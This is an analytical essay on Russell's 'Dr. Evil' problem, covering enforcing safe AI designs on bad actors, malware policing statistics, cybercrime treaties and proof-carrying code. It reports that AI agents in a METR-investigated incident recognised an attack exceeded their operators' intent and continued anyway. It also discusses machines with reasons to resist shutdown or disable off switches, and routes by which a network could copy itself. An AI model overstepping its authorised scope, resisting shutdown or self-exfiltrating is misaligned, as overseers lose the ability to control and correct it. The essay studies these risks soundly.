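# Stuart Russell's "Dr. Evil" problem: how to enforce safe AI designs on people who do not want them

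## What Russell argued in 2019, and whether the argument holds

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), he proposed a way to build AI systems that would stay under human control however capable they became. The last chapter discusses a problem that the proposal leaves open. Even if researchers found a safe design and proved that it worked, criminals, terrorists and some governments would still have reasons to build something else. Russell called these people Dr. Evil, after the would-be world conqueror in the Austin Powers films, and the difficulty is now known as the Dr. Evil problem.

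The passage takes up little more than a page and reaches the modest conclusion that bad actors create "a very serious policing problem". Russell thinks the rules are worth having anyway, and he does not say that enforcement is impossible.

### The design that Dr. Evil would avoid

Russell criticises what he calls the standard model, in which people build a machine that optimises, give it a fixed objective and let it run. This worked while machines were weak, because anyone who had put in the wrong objective could switch the machine off and try again. A capable machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent that, since it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Russell pointed out that many systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, guided by a reward signal)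 do not contain a representation of their objective, which means nothing inside them could register that the objective was wrong.

His alternative is provably beneficial AI, which rests on three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its evidence about them ultimately comes from human behaviour.

The uncertainty does most of the work, and Russell shows how with a robot assistant, Robbie, that could book an expensive hotel for its owner, Harriet. Robbie's estimate of what the booking is worth to her is uniform between −40 and +60. It has three options:

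- Book at once. The expected value is the midpoint, +10.
- Drop the plan, for a value of 0.
- Explain the plan and let Harriet veto it. There is a 40 per cent chance that she would hate the hotel, in which case she switches Robbie off and the result is 0. There is a 60 per cent chance that she would like it, and then the average value is 30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Waiting beats booking by 8 because the veto removes a 40 per cent chance of a hotel worth −20 on average. The theorem generalizes this example. If U is the plan's value to Harriet, waiting is worth the expectation of max(U, 0), which is at least 0 and at least the expectation of U. It is strictly greater than both whenever the machine gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative.

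The case for deferring depends on three assumptions. If being asked bothers Harriet by more than 8 units of value, Robbie does better to book without asking. Harriet must also be a decent judge. If she decides wrongly a fraction p of the time, waiting is worth 18 − 26p, and its advantage over booking disappears when p reaches about 31 per cent. Russell's example of a poor judge is a two-year-old passenger who wants to switch off a self-driving car on the freeway. Finally, the machine must not rule out Harriet's true preferences in advance. If Robbie starts out certain that she values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, and the true figure is 12, it will end up certain of 25 and stop deferring to her.

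All of this concerns a machine with the right design. The theorem has no bearing on who will build one.

### From design templates to Dr. Evil

Russell raises the Dr. Evil problem while discussing regulation. In 2019 many bodies wanted to govern AI, and the World Economic Forum had counted nearly three hundred separate efforts to write ethical principles. Russell thought they lacked a rule that anyone could apply. He thought a law requiring AI to be "safe and controllable" would have no force, because the words had no precise meaning and engineers had no accepted method for building AI that met either requirement. He therefore asks the reader to imagine, optimistically, that a few years later both mathematics and working products have confirmed the provably beneficial approach.

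Regulators could then specify design templates. A program would have to conform to one before anyone could sell it or connect it to the internet, much as an app has to pass tests before Apple or Google will allow it in their stores. Vendors could propose other templates if they proved that these met the safety requirements. Russell also suggests channels for reporting faults, updates for systems that misbehave, professional codes of conduct and changes to what students learn.

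He expects the software industry to fight this. Drug companies have to show in clinical trials that a product is safe and that it works, while he describes the rules for software companies as "the empty set". He thinks software companies will give way eventually, and hopes it will not take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

Regulation would be painful for the industry and intolerable for Dr. Evil. Russell has "no doubt" that criminals, terrorists and rogue nations would have an incentive to get round any constraint on design, so that they could control weapons or plan and commit crimes. The danger, he writes, is less that their schemes would succeed than that "they would fail by losing control over poorly designed intelligent systems". He worries most about systems with evil objectives and access to weapons.

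Russell argues that regulation is worthwhile even if the worst people will ignore it, just as we have laws against murder even though people often break them. He expects enforcement to be hard because, he says, we are already losing the battle against malware and cybercrime (he cites an estimate of over two billion victims and a cost of around $600 billion a year). Highly intelligent malware would be harder to defeat. He gives only qualified support to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of using good AI to destroy bad AI, and would rather stop bad AI from appearing.

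Russell's proposed first step is an international campaign against cybercrime, including an expansion of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on the subject. The campaign would provide an organisational model for later efforts to prevent uncontrolled AI programs. It would also spread the understanding that creating them, deliberately or carelessly, is "in the long run a suicidal act", comparable to creating pandemic organisms.

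Taken apart, the argument needs four claims:

1. Someone can produce a safe design that an inspector can check.
2. That design is of little use to some people, who therefore have a reason to avoid it.
3. Those people can get hold of powerful unsafe AI.
4. What follows, whether or not it goes to plan, is bad enough to call for more than ordinary policing.

Russell never claimed that a checkable safe design already exists. Elsewhere in the book he writes that researchers are only just beginning to analyse even the simplest real decision-making systems. Großmann's survey, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), goes further and argues that general guarantees are out of reach. It reports that deciding whether a simple feed-forward network satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on all possible inputs is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the networks grow. For architectures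 that can carry out any computation, the problem is undecidable.

These are worst-case results, as Großmann acknowledges, about procedures that must return a verdict on every system. An inspector with Russell's templates has an easier job, because they can reject any program submitted without a proof. Großmann also objects that a proof holds only relative to a specification and a model of the world, either of which may be wrong. That objection is harder to answer. But even if no safe design ever appears, the Dr. Evil problem remains, because everyone who builds AI, including people with bad intentions, will then be building unsafe AI.

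### Would a safe machine be any use to a villain?

The hotel calculation has no term for anyone except Harriet. If Harriet is Dr. Evil and the plan is a bank robbery, waiting for her approval is still worth 18, because the calculation leaves out the bank's losses.

Russell discusses this in his ninth chapter, where he calls a machine that serves only its owner "loyal AI". In his example, Harriet has a meeting that clashes with her anniversary dinner, so her robot, Robbie, arranges a "computer malfunction" to delay the plane of the person she is due to meet. Making owners legally liable would not help, he argues, because a loyal machine would then do the same things undetectably. If its owner were a sadist, it would look for ways to hurt people.

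Russell considers a machine that gives everyone's preferences equal weight, but this alone does not keep malice from influencing it. In his model, a person's utility is their own well-being plus a "caring factor" times the well-being of someone else. If Alice's factor for Bob is C and Bob is indifferent to Alice, the sum of their utilities counts Alice's well-being once and Bob's 1 + C times. At C = −0.5, Bob's well-being gets half weight. At C = −2, its weight is −1, so a machine that maximises the sum will act to make him miserable. A thousand people with a factor of −0.002 each would have the same effect. Russell's remedy, which comes from the economist John Harsanyi, is to leave malicious preferences out of the sum, which restores Bob to full weight. He recommends it with some caution, since envy and pride have the same mathematical form as sadism and are far more common.

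A machine with that rule would make a poor accomplice, so Dr. Evil has a motive to seek a different design, and so do less malicious people. Russell imagines Harriet coming home hungry to find her robot, Robbie, on its way to Somalia, where people need help more than she needs dinner. No one would buy that robot. He concedes that Robbie will need some loyalty to its owner, perhaps an amount related to the price she paid. More loyalty makes the machine easier to sell but also more useful to a selfish or criminal owner, and the tenth chapter does not settle how much the templates would allow.

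Much alignment work in practice aims at something closer to loyalty. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, start from the usual narrow definition, on which a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A person who cannot control an AI system cannot reliably use it to carry out a plan, good or bad, and alignment supplies that control. So a method that makes a machine less likely to seize power for itself may also make it more useful to a human who wants to seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that many current techniques, with their foreseeable improvements, have this effect. Their claim concerns future AI that outdoes humans at virtually all intellectual work, though they think a milder version of the tradeoff might hold for present systems.

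Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think methods could in principle reduce the risk of misalignment without increasing the risk of misuse, because an AI can be aligned to something other than its user's wishes. One of their examples is a system whose final goal is to save humans from harm, which would probably be of little use to a tyrant. In practice, they put their hopes in robustness, control methods and especially good governance.

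A machine that refuses to harm anyone can refuse only the requests it recognises as harmful. Großmann describes a small hacking group facing unfamiliar software. An aligned assistant explains the architecture, interprets some logs and adapts existing code. Each request is acceptable by itself, but together they make the break-in feasible. Großmann also cites a game-theoretic result from Mattsson and colleagues that if an AI system cannot tell benign users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the benign users also helps the malicious ones. So the claim that a villain must avoid the safe design is only partly true, because Dr. Evil can do some of his work on machines that pass inspection.

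### Schemes that fail, and schemes that do not

The tradeoff also means that Russell's view that the main danger is evil schemes failing holds only if the known ways of controlling AI also prevent its use for evil. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree with him about unaligned systems, since nobody can establish a dictatorship with a machine he cannot direct. But if researchers publish methods that make a machine reliably loyal, Dr. Evil can copy them, and he has every reason to, because he wants an obedient machine too. His schemes are then more likely to succeed, and misuse becomes a greater danger than loss of control. Russell's own hotel example suggests that methods of control need not prevent villainy, because Robbie defers to Harriet without considering anyone else's interests.

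For now, careless developers seem likely to lose control of their AI systems, because this happens even to careful ones. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The AI agents noted in their output that the attack fell outside what their operators intended, but they continued anyway. One of them wrote, "Task impossible, peers doing it". A criminal gang with a worse design and no testing team has little reason to expect better control over its AI.

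The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people overestimate the danger from villains. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2018) multiplies the proportion of people who want mass murder by the proportion of those able to make an effective cyber or biological weapon, the proportion of their schemes that succeed, and the proportion of successes that end civilisation instead of doing damage from which life recovers. For illustration, if one person in a million has the wish, one in a thousand of those has the skill, one scheme in a hundred works and one success in a hundred ends civilisation, a world of eight billion people would produce 0.0008 such catastrophes.

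AI changes at least two of these fractions. Help like that given to the hacking group raises the share of malicious people who are competent. And Pinker's chain excludes every villain whose plan fails, but on Russell's account they should be counted. If a failed scheme were as dangerous as a successful one, the illustrative total would rise a hundredfold, to 0.08. That surely overstates Russell's case, since most failed plots come to nothing, and a villain who never obtains a powerful system cannot lose control of one, so the risk depends heavily on who can get access to such systems.

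Pinker and Russell debated AI risk in June 2020 on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Pinker objected that no sensible designer would give a machine a single goal and control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it first. Russell answered that testing can miss faults. Intel ran billions of test multiplications on its Pentium chip and still overlooked a fault in the circuit. He added that sensible people do deploy bad objectives. When he asked the AI researcher Yann LeCun why Facebook had stopped optimising for clicks, LeCun told him that clicks were the wrong objective.

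I think Russell has the stronger argument, based on the Facebook case alone. But their disagreement matters less to the Dr. Evil problem than it seems to, because Pinker was relying on the ordinary prudence of engineers, and nobody can rely on Dr. Evil to be prudent.

Russell and Pinker's exchange about weapons bears more directly on Pinker's fractions. Pinker had suggested that smart weapons might compare well with the bombs and artillery that have killed people by the millions. Russell replied that private owners hold a hundred million or more Kalashnikovs, but each needs a person to carry it, and a million soldiers in the field need another ten million people to feed, train and transport them. Autonomous weapons don't need all these people. Mass killing has usually required many willing people, which limits who can attempt it, and AI could remove that limit.

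The comparison with murder is a good reply to anyone who thinks rules are pointless because villains break them, but it is a poor guide to how much enforcement is enough. A country can survive some murders. If one escaped AI system could do irreparable harm, police would have to stop every attempt, and police who stop 99 in every 100 have only a 37 per cent chance of stopping a hundred in a row.

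### Who Dr. Evil is

Critch and Russell (2023) later wrote in *TASRA* that the 2019 picture of one human and one machine "is not enough". They consider more actors and sort the large-scale risks of AI by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one, and whether they meant it. They borrow the method from safety engineers, who draw a tree of possible failures in which the branches at each fork cover every case.

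Their tree has six endings. In two, criminals or states use AI as a weapon. In another, companies know that a product does harm and carry on out of indifference. In two more, a product has a much bigger effect than its makers expected, or a worse one. In the remaining one, no one in particular is responsible, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes.

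Policing works differently for criminals, states and indifferent companies. Criminals hide, but most of them live within reach of some police force. A state that wants unsafe AI writes its own laws, and no court has the power over it that a court has over a murderer. Checks against a template work best on an indifferent company, because it has an address, customers and assets. But it can also lobby against regulation, and Critch and Russell point to the oil companies' record of interfering with it.

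Russell had used the same industry as an example on the podcast. Following the computer scientist Danny Hillis, he described it as a profit-maximising algorithm that has outwitted the rest of the human race. Pinker offered the simpler explanation that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. On either account, the harm came from legal business and did not require a villain.

Checks on individual programs are least useful when no single program is at fault. Großmann argues that a group of aligned agents is not necessarily aligned, and cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Organisations of several agents met business goals more effectively than single agents did, but scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann adds that no such study shows that the individual agents were perfectly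 aligned. Even so, an inspector who examined only single agents could have missed the organisations' worse ethical performance.

Russell's appeal to self-preservation also works better on some of these groups than others. It might persuade a government, or a gang that hopes to enjoy the proceeds, if they believe they would lose control. A company that sees only a small risk in its own product will probably discount the appeal. It will not persuade a terrorist who welcomes mass death, and it is unlikely to persuade anyone who is confident, rightly or wrongly, that his own machine will obey him.

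## Catching and punishing offenders: what the record on malware shows

The usual way to deal with villains who ignore appeals is to catch and punish them. Russell expects this to be hard with AI because authorities already struggle to do it with malware, software written to damage, spy on or take over computers. Malware is the nearest thing to unsafe AI that police have dealt with, and there are now several more years of figures on it than Russell had in 2019.

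### Why malware is hard to police

Malware is free to copy, so one skilled author can supply thousands of people who could never have written it. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is the clearest case. Lewis (2018) put the median price of a ransomware package at $10 in *Economic Impact of Cybercrime*, a report for the security company McAfee and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Instead of selling their programs, many authors run a platform, let "affiliates" pick the targets, and take a cut of each ransom.

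People who write malware are hard to find. The Tor network hides them by passing their encrypted traffic through a chain of random relays, and mixing services hide their payments by pooling many people's bitcoins and paying them back shuffled. Even when police identify a suspect, the person often lives abroad. Lewis thought the best cybercriminals lived in Russia, where they were largely immune from prosecution as long as they did not travel. One of the men who hacked Yahoo for Russian intelligence also used the stolen data for his own spam and card fraud.

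The job is harder still because most computers, by default, run any program the user opens unless security software recognises it as bad. That usually requires someone to have seen the program, or something like it, before. Criminals have automated writing malware, and the estimates Lewis collected ranged from 300,000 to a million new malicious programs a day.

### Where Russell's figures came from

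In an endnote, Russell cites Security Magazine's *Cybercrime Cost $600 Billion and Targets Banks First* for his two figures, over two billion victims and about $600 billion a year. The article gives only the second figure, but Lewis's report, which it summarises, gives both.

The two billion are people whose personal information criminals had at some time stolen or compromised, which Lewis estimated to be two thirds of everyone online. Many of them lost nothing else, so the figure is not a count of people who lose money each year. In American figures for identity theft that Lewis cites, only 14 per cent of victims were out of pocket, and about half of those lost $99 or less.

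The $600 billion is the top of a range that starts at $445 billion. Lewis began with the countries that had credible data on their losses, which made up about two thirds of the world economy, and applied their loss rate to the rest. He then checked the plausibility of the result against estimates for piracy, pilferage and drug trafficking. Besides what criminals take, his total includes security spending, insurance, damaged reputations and business that people avoid doing online. A country's "cost of cybercrime" could therefore rise if it doubled its security budget, even if thefts fell by half.

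Lewis's numbers for stolen intellectual property are hard to reconcile. He attributes at least a quarter of his $600 billion total to it, which would be at least $150 billion, but two pages later he estimates $50 billion to $60 billion worldwide. SiliconANGLE's *McAfee* (2018), a news story from the day the report was published, criticizes it for taking "some liberties" in reaching its headline figure.

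Researchers had objected to this kind of estimate long before. In 2011 the defence contractor Detica put the cost of cybercrime to Britain at £27 billion a year, including £21 billion in losses to companies. Few experts believed it, and the Ministry of Defence asked for a second opinion. Anderson, Barton and colleagues gave one in 2012 in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*. They pointed out that many of the surveys come from antivirus vendors and police agencies, which often have an agenda. They also separated what criminals earn from what victims lose and what everyone spends on defence. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over a billion dollars blocking spam. By their count, the new computer crimes cost a typical citizen only tens of pence a year, against a few hundred pounds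 for traditional tax and welfare fraud.

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) also shows how a single unverified answer can inflate a survey's estimate of national losses. Suppose that one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000 and nobody else reports a loss. The average loss is $50, and multiplying by 200 million adults gives a national loss of $10 billion. Exaggerations do not cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. In a 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission, keeping two answers that the researchers threw out would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the estimate.

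Lewis did not rely on a single survey of this kind, though the national figures he used may have brought such errors into his estimate. He worried more about undercounting, since by one British estimate victims report only 13 per cent of cybercrimes. The true cost could be well above or below $600 billion.

Showing that anyone was losing a battle would take a trend, not just an exact total, and Lewis's figures are weak evidence of a trend. His range for 2014 was $345 billion to $445 billion, and his new range starts at $445 billion, so the cost might have grown by 74 per cent or not at all.

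Fraud totals can also mislead unless they are compared with total spending. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2019 repeat of an earlier study by Anderson, Barton and several colleagues, found that about half of all property crime was by then online. Their summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, added that payment fraud had doubled since 2012 but had fallen slightly as a proportion of the money people spent, so the rise in the total did not mean that banks were losing ground.

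These critics nevertheless come close to Russell's conclusion. They think most cybercriminals go unpunished, and want governments to spend less on antivirus software and more on arrests. They also point out that a small number of gangs are behind many of the incidents, a reason for optimism that Russell does not mention. A senior British police official estimated in 2015 that much of the trade in criminal tools and services depended on 100 to 200 people.

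### Are the police losing?

Complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center have grown. It received 288,000 in 2015, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*. FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026) gives totals of 859,532 for 2024 and 1,008,597 for 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion in 2025. Losses rose 26 per cent that year, according to Even Keel News (2026).

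Very little of this money went to people who write malware. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of the losses, mostly from victims whom someone talked into sending money, according to FBI figures in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Ransomware accounted for $32.3 million, or about 0.15 per cent of the total. Security Point Break (2026) notes that the FBI considers the ransomware figure too low because many victims leave out the cost of lost business and repairs. The FBI totals are therefore poor evidence about malware, although they are good evidence that online crime is growing.

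Ransom payments are a better measure, and they have stopped rising. The payments that banks reported to the US Treasury rose 77 per cent in 2023, to $1.1 billion, and then fell in 2024, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026). The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025* reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that payments fell a further 8 per cent in 2025, to about $820 million, even though gangs claimed about 50 per cent more attacks. The share of victims who paid fell from 63 to 29 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*.

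If claimed attacks are a fair guide to real ones, the number of paying victims fell by about 31 per cent (1.5 × 29/63 = 0.69), and those who paid must have paid about a third more on average. The fall in total payments may not last, because Chainalysis expects to trace more payments for 2025. A final figure of $900 million would put the year about level with 2024, even though criminals claimed about 50 per cent more attacks.

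Police can take some of the credit. In February 2024 an international operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency seized the servers of LockBit, then the most prolific ransomware group, which ran a platform for affiliates. Its administrator had a new site running within a week. In May the British, American and Australian governments named him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian living beyond their reach. But LockBit depended on criminals trusting it, and the publicity hurt its business. Chainalysis found that payments to LockBit fell by about 79 per cent in the second half of the year. Lewis describes a similar effect from 2017, when Europol saw the market for exploit kits (ready-made tools for breaking into computers) shrink after the leading products shut down, because the replacements were not as good.

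Neither success reduced the number of people trying, and 2025 was the most active year for ransomware on record. A takedown does lasting damage to a gang, but its affiliates can take their skills to another platform, and its administrator may never stand trial.

### The treaties

Bringing an administrator to trial usually requires another government's help, which is why Russell wanted to expand the Budapest Convention. Its members agree to outlaw the same computer crimes, preserve evidence for one another and cooperate on extradition. When Lewis wrote, Russia opposed it as intrusive, and China, India and Brazil refused to sign a treaty they had not helped to negotiate.

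The convention has since grown from a little over sixty member states in 2019 to more than seventy-five in 2025, with Brazil among the new members. In 2022 the Council of Europe opened a protocol that would let investigators ask for some data directly from companies in other member states, but by 2025 it still did not have the five ratifications it needed to take effect.

Russia proposed a rival treaty at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and about seventy states, including Russia and China, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification, which is a separate step from signing. Human rights groups oppose it because they fear governments will use it to pursue their critics abroad.

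Russell got much of the expansion he asked for, but it does not include Russia, which shelters the most skilled offenders. Russia may join the UN treaty, but that probably wouldn't help with a case like Khoroshev's, because both treaties let a state refuse to extradite its own citizens as long as it refers the case to its own prosecutors when asked.

Neither treaty makes it a crime to build unsafe AI. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention comes closest, requiring members to outlaw making or selling programs designed primarily for computer crime. That might cover a model trained for hacking, but it would not cover a general-purpose system whose makers were careless, and Russell wants to prevent such systems too.

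### What AI has changed so far

In its report for 2025, the FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time, recording 22,364 with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*. Those losses were about 4 per cent of all reported losses. The scammers used AI to clone voices, invent social media profiles and fake identity documents. The true share is probably higher, since victims cannot always tell that a voice was artificial.

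In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*.

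The NCSC thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This is only partly reassuring. Lewis was already complaining in 2018 that many users failed to take the most basic protective measures, and when attacks are cheap, an attacker can try more targets and find more of the unprotected ones.

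Figures from the security firm VulnCheck show how quantity alone can make things worse. Clubic, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reported that the world had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4 per cent of the flaws in both years. That sounds like a stable situation. But 1.4 per cent of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws, while 1.4 per cent of fewer than 50,000 is fewer than 700, so defenders faced twice as many flaws that someone was actually using. (These are counts of flaws and not of victims, and a flaw that a friendly researcher finds first is one that the maker can fix.)

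The evidence from 2026 supports the claim that ordinary attacks become harder to keep up with when AI makes them easy to launch, which is more modest than Russell's claim about highly intelligent malware.

### How far AI resembles malware

A trained AI model is a file, and it poses most of the same problems for police as malware. Anyone who has the file can copy it for free and send it abroad. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and alter its trained parameters, nobody can recall it once people have copies.

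A criminal can buy ransomware for ten dollars, but training a powerful AI model takes a great deal of money and thousands of specialised chips. Few organisations can do it, and most of them have a known address, unlike the 100 or 200 people behind the trade in criminal tools. Governments therefore have a much better chance of stopping unsafe AI at its source than they ever had with malware, but they lose this advantage once someone publishes or steals the model file.

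Thieves are easier to catch than some of the people Russell fears, such as terrorists who want destruction for its own sake, because a thief has to collect what he steals and the police can intercept him when he tries. In 2025 an FBI team handled attempted thefts of $1.16 billion and froze $679 million of that before the criminals could take it.

The comparison with malware is weakest on how much failure people can accept. Lewis was surprised that many big companies treat their losses from hacking as a cost of doing business. The operation against LockBit succeeded by that standard because the gang lost most of its income, even though its administrator stayed free and was back within a week. If the gang had been running an AI system capable of irreparable harm, the system could have done that harm within that week.

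Malware is a mild example of something that spreads faster than the police can act. In May 2017 WannaCry, a ransomware worm that copied itself between computers without anyone directing it, hit more than a third of Britain's National Health Service trusts, which had to cancel almost 7,000 appointments and operations. The US government charged a North Korean programmer sixteen months later but could not arrest him. The worm had been brought under control long before then, largely by luck. Within hours of the outbreak, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address he had found in its code, and this turned out to trigger an off switch. A capable machine built on Russell's standard model would have a reason to disable such a switch before anyone found it.

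## Making computers refuse programs that are not proved safe

Police usually act after a program has done damage. In 2023 Russell began to argue for stopping it earlier, by having computers refuse to run any program that came without evidence of its safety. It would then matter much less who wrote a program or where they lived. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), an interview with Russell, reports that chips with such a check are his best bet for preventing unsafe AI, though he expects them to be a challenge.

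### From policing people to changing machines

In his 2023 slides *Safe AI*, Russell sketched the idea in three lines and called it a "certifying digital ecosystem". Software would carry certificates or proofs of safety, hardware would require certified software, and software would require certifying hardware.

Russell gave his reasons that July to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony*, he listed four lines of research into AI that is safe by design, but conceded that none of them deals with people who deliberately deploy something else. He thought that policing the spread of software was "essentially impossible". Anyone can copy a file for free and post it anonymously. Chips looked more promising, because very few companies can make advanced ones, and their factories cost tens of billions of dollars and can't be built in secret. Governments could therefore require those few companies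 to build a check into every chip.

Russell calls today's computers type-A machines, which run any program unless they detect that it is malicious. He wants to replace them with type-B machines, which require evidence that a program is safe before running it. At first, the evidence could be a cryptographic signature, which shows that an authorised company issued the program and that nobody has altered it since. Many web browsers already check signatures. But a signature shows only who vouches for a program, and somebody has to decide who may sign. Russell would rather have each program arrive with a proof of safety that the chip itself can check.

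He admits that the switch would take a huge effort from governments, industry and users. Software companies could speed it up by releasing new versions that run only on type-B machines. In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he said this would create a network effect, since people who wanted the latest software would have to buy the new hardware. That pressure works on ordinary customers but not on Dr. Evil, who can write or steal his own software. Stopping him depends on whether he can still get a type-A chip.

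Russell's *Written Statement* (2023), sent to a Senate forum in December, added a way to stop systems that are already in use. Developers would have to prove that their systems would not cross certain "red lines", such as copying themselves or breaking into other computers. Any system that crossed one would have to be shut down, including every copy if the system was open-source. Each copy would therefore have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator terminate it.

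Anyone who can alter a program can delete its termination code, and Russell notes in the same statement that removing the safeguards from open-source models is "trivially easy". Termination code would constrain Dr. Evil only if his chips refused to run copies without it, so the December proposal depends on the one from July.

Russell was still making the case in January 2026, in a question session for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, of which he is president. *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of the session, reports that he had consulted chip designers, internet architects, security experts and specialists in formal proof, and found them "reasonably optimistic". He said that, as a side benefit, the new machines would gradually eliminate malware, since it could not carry a proof of safety either.

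### How a program can carry its own proof

The method Russell has in mind is proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. They wanted an operating system to accept small programs from strangers without taking a risk and without slowing the programs down. It works like this:

1. The owner of the computer publishes a rule, called the specification.
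2. Whoever supplies the program also supplies a mathematical proof that it obeys the rule.
3. A small checker on the computer goes through the proof, making sure that each step is valid and that the proof is about this exact program.
4. If every step holds, the program runs. Otherwise the computer discards it.

Suppose a program has 100 memory cells of its own, numbered 0 to 99, and must never write anywhere else. The program sets a counter *i* to 0. As long as *i* is less than 100, it writes a zero into cell *i*, adds 1 to *i* and repeats.

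The checker finds one instruction that writes to memory, so it needs a proof that *i* is between 0 and 99 whenever the program reaches that instruction. The supplier's proof first shows that *i* is never negative, because it starts at 0 and the program only adds 1 to it. The program writes only after testing that *i* is less than 100, and since *i* is a whole number, it is then at most 99. So every write is to one of the program's own cells.

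If an attacker changes the 100 to 101, the test guarantees only that *i* is at most 100. The last step of the proof then fails, and the computer rejects the program. This check requires no information about who wrote the program or why.

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, which pick out particular kinds of network traffic. Checking a proof took one to three milliseconds and happened only once. The filters then ran faster than equivalents that used other safety methods, because they did not need to test each memory access.

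Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is easy. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of a 300-line checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, which can check proofs from almost any branch of mathematics. The supplier has to find the proof, so the undecidability results that Großmann cites don't stop the checker from working. However, the computer will also reject safe programs if their suppliers could not find a proof.

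### When the program is a neural network

The rule could instead be "does not copy itself to other computers", and the program could be a neural network, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Running a network means multiplying and adding long lists of numbers in a fixed order. The proof that this arithmetic uses only the program's own memory is much like the proof above, and it holds whatever the numbers are.

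But the network's arithmetic only produces text, and any copying would be done by other software that carries out some of that text as commands. One of those commands might upload the network's file to a rented computer. Whether the network ever produces such a command depends on billions of learned numbers and on every input it could receive, so there is no single line, like the test that *i* is less than 100, on which a proof could rest.

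The rule is also vaguer than it looks. An engineer who makes a backup deliberately copies the network. A network could train another one to behave as it does without copying any of its numbers, or persuade a person to copy it. Someone has to decide which of these the rule forbids, then write that decision in symbols that a checker can compare with a program.

It is easier to prove something about the software around the network. Suppose this software can send out no more than 1,000 bytes a second. A network stored in a one-terabyte file would then need a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to send out a copy of itself. Engineers could prove such a limit with existing methods. It would allow a text conversation, but not an agent that has to move large files. However, the limit does not stop the network's owner, Dr. Evil, from copying the file himself.

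### A world of provable machines

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, agree that neural networks are too messy to verify, so they mostly propose to stop deploying them. Networks would still do the learning, which they are very good at. Other AI tools would then extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof attached. AI could write the code and the proof, but people would control the specification, and AI would never write the checker.

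Tegmark and Omohundro would put checks in many machines besides computers, so that Dr. Evil would have to defeat several independent checks. They imagine a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and releases the virus from drones. With the checks in place, the design software would not produce the virus without a proof that it was harmless, the chips would not run uncertified software, the DNA synthesis machine would not start and the drones would not fly.

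They also argue that only proof is enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists that it will stay safe, some sequence of events must make it unsafe, and a capable enough AI may find that sequence. This reasoning is sound for a computer that someone has described completely, but the shortest proof could be too long to be practical. Just 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a proof that had to go through them one by one could not be finished in practice. An engineer may therefore fail to find a proof for a safe system.

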